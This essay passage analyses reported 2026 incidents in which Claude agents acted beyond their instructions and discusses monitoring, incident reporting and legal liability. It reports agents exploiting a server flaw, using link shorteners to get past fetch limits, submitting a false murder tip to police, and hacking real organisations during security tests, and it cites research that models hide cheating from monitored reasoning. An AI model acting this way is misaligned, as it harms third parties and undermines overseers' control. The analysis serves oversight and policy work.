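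When a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint it was given, some researchers interpret the omission as an attempt to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues reply that we don't know how often a model would leave out a hint by chance, and that researchers dispute whether the text reflects the underlying computation. They also mention research suggesting that models learn to keep their cheating out of the text when developers monitor it for cheating. Penalising incriminating reasoning may therefore make the reasoning look more innocent without changing the agent's conduct. It is safer to compare the text with what the agent did.

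### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of actions Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and the company notified each of them.

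The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page with a form for tips about an unsolved killing. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The site hadn't described the killer.

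According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

The police never investigated the tip, because their website had marked it as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the police didn't know about it until the company told them on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of those days.

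Journalists described the same act differently. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model as "posing as a person" who might know something. That matches how a detective would have read the tip, but it also suggests a deliberate impostor. Novaknown explains that the page asked anyone who knew something to come forward, and that the model "wrote back as that person", which is closer to describing a system that fills whatever role it encounters. The tip was false on either description, and if the spam filter had missed it, it could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent passer-by.

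### Malice, malfunction or persistence

How people interpret the tip affects what they would do about it:

| Interpretation | Corrective step | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Malice: Claude wanted to mislead the police | Withdraw the model and look for other sabotage | It fills in harmless forms with equally invented details |
| Malfunction: the set-up or instructions were faulty | Forbid form submissions and test on copies of websites | It does the same thing when the instructions are clear |
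| Persistence: Claude pursued its task past a restriction | Train it to stop and ask, and enforce limits in software | There was no restriction in its way |

Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the model acted out of malice. It was working through random pages and would presumably have filled in a form on a mundane topic just as readily.

Fortune quotes Anthropic as calling most of the reported behaviours a form of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This fits the fee, the token and the link shorteners well, but it fits the police tip less well, because the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms and nothing seems to have been blocking the task. The tip looks more like the result of a gap in the instructions, combined with a model that didn't treat inventing a witness as out of bounds. A person hired to try out websites wouldn't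 need to be told not to make up evidence about a murder. Adding "don't submit forms" to the instructions would close this particular gap but not others.

Some earlier and more serious incidents allow a better test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

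Many accounts therefore blame the set-up. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the earlier incidents as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

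The false belief does not fully explain the attacks. Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Repairing the configuration would therefore have prevented these incidents without removing the tendency behind them.

The same report also gives evidence against malice. Claude kept trying to solve the exercises it had been given, never tried to conceal its actions and in some cases tried to stop the task. An expert named Gan makes the general point in Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that if we give an AI a goal and let it decide how to reach it, we shouldn't be surprised when it takes actions that satisfy the goal but that we didn't intend.

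Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case at AISI in which testers gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, rather than through a configuration mistake, while it tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The model was running without its usual security safeguards and had been asked to break into something, so this rate is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use, such as helping a customer with a spreadsheet.

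Anthropic's response to the October cases makes sense under more than one interpretation of what caused them. It is changing how it trains Claude and has built monitoring tools. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these tools blocked every case the company described. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools are reliable. Switching off access works whether the cause was malice, malfunction or persistence, so it is a good emergency measure. It can't be permanent, because some of those evaluations exist to grade Claude on real websites, and customers want agents that can use such sites.

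### Checking actions without settling the motive

An action log records what an agent did, such as each page it opened, form it submitted or file it deleted. Reviewers can spot a problem in the log without working out the agent's motives, but they do have to read it. A murder tip sat unread in Anthropic's logs for ten weeks.

Searching transcripts for incidents is difficult at this scale. For its September report, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing material to share with METR, an independent evaluator, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

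Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but doesn't prove much about the search, because a method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic could test the search more thoroughly by planting a few hundred fake incidents in the logs and counting how many it finds. Using another company's model for some of the review would also help, in case Claude tends to overlook its own behavior.

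Incident reports let outsiders learn from the logs if the reports include both the number of incidents and the number of runs or transcripts checked. AISI's result was 9 in 43 runs, or about 21%, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Rijo points out that the October report omits how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reviewed and in what share of runs these behaviours appeared. A reader therefore can't tell whether events like the police tip are rare or common. Summerfield and colleagues similarly want research on scheming to include a count of how often each striking example happened.

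A regulator could go further and set an outcome standard, which limits how often a kind of harm may occur, whatever the cause. Suppose it allowed no more than one unauthorised form submission in 10,000 tasks. An agent whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a violation, since (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A developer would therefore need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its agent met the standard, which is a lot of testing for a small company but not for a large one.

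Another weakness of tests is that models can often distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean a model detects when it is being tested itself. A regulator could avoid having to settle that question by also requiring counts from real use.

People outside the company also need a way to complain. The operator of one link-shortening service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic, but the Philadelphia police couldn't have done so because they didn't know that an AI had written to them. If agents had to label every form they submit with their operator's name and a contact address, recipients could report problems the same day. A label would also have helped in October, when Meta blamed the No Kings suspension on a Claude tool without naming whoever was running it. EU law already requires platforms to send statements of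 reasons to their users, but not to outsiders whose websites an agent has used.

### Who pays when nobody meant it

Courts can also compensate people without deciding what an agent wanted. American law has several rules for converting a jury's percentages of fault into damages, and Nguyen and colleagues tested some of them on their mock jurors. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any defendant at fault, which matters when another defendant cannot pay.

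Suppose jurors give the agent's company 40% of the fault for the deleted records, the restaurant owner 40% and the neighbour 20%. The neighbour has lost $100,000 and the restaurant owner is broke. Now suppose that blame leakage moves 15 points away from the company, leaving it with 25%, the owner with 50% and the neighbour with 25%. The neighbour could collect:

| Rule | Before the leakage | After it |
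|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the neighbour when blame shifts to the user, but not when it shifts to the neighbour. In states that apply contributory negligence, a neighbour with even 1% of the fault would get nothing under either liability rule.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making joint and several liability apply to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Critics could object that a company with 1% of the fault might end up paying nearly the whole bill, or that jurors who knew the consequences might adjust their percentages to spare or punish a company. The experiment tested the second possibility by teaching some jurors the rule and showing them the resulting payments as they typed. They rarely moved a party's fault across the threshold that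 would change who paid, and those who did gave other reasons for the change.

These rules all require proof of carelessness. Strict liability drops that requirement, so a company pays for certain harms however careful it was. The European Union's new product liability rules, for products marketed after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of fault. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The rules cover destroyed data only if it wasn't used professionally, so the neighbour couldn't use them to recover the value of a shop's order records.

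Strict liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that they understand better than their customers do. But it also raises the price of agents and can make a careful company pay as much as a careless one. It does little about harms like the false tip, which cost nobody a measurable sum. For those, logs and incident reports matter more than damages.

A 2026 Colorado law deals with fault more narrowly. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, the law covers discrimination claims about important decisions that automated technology has materially influenced, and divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. It could apply to a biased hiring algorithm like AeonTech's, but not to the deleted records or the tip. A court applying it would need to know what each company had done or failed to do, but not whether the software was prejudiced.

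### What the people ordered and knew

The motives of the people instructing an agent still matter. Suppose a company told its agent to flood a police force with invented tips. The website would receive the same kind of form that Claude submitted, but compensation would hardly be an adequate response. The two cases would differ in the instructions, so a log has to record what people told the agent as well as what it did.

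Anthropic's account of its own instructions makes it look very unlikely that the AI in the Philadelphia case was ordered to act as it did. But the company wrote the instructions, ran the test, kept the logs and published the report. An outside evaluator with access to the original transcripts could confirm the account in an afternoon.

When an AI agent causes harm, it is more useful to ask what the operator knew about the agent's usual behavior, and what it allowed the agent to do anyway, than to ask whether anyone ordered the harm. The honest answer to the second question will often be no, because agents are meant to work without people specifying each step. That answer could benefit the operator, since Carro and Lagnado found that people blame the AI more when it chooses the means itself.

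The answer can change over time, as it did with Facebook's reshare weight. In July, Anthropic may not have foreseen that a model trying out web pages would send the police a false witness statement, but it has since written a report about the incident. If another of its agents did the same thing next year because the instructions still allowed it, the company would have known about the risk and accepted it, even if the two tips were identical.

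The same kind of question applies to the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the tip and its call to the police. The company may have spent them confirming what had happened, or waiting until its report was nearly ready. The employees' emails could probably show which, but Claude's transcripts can't.
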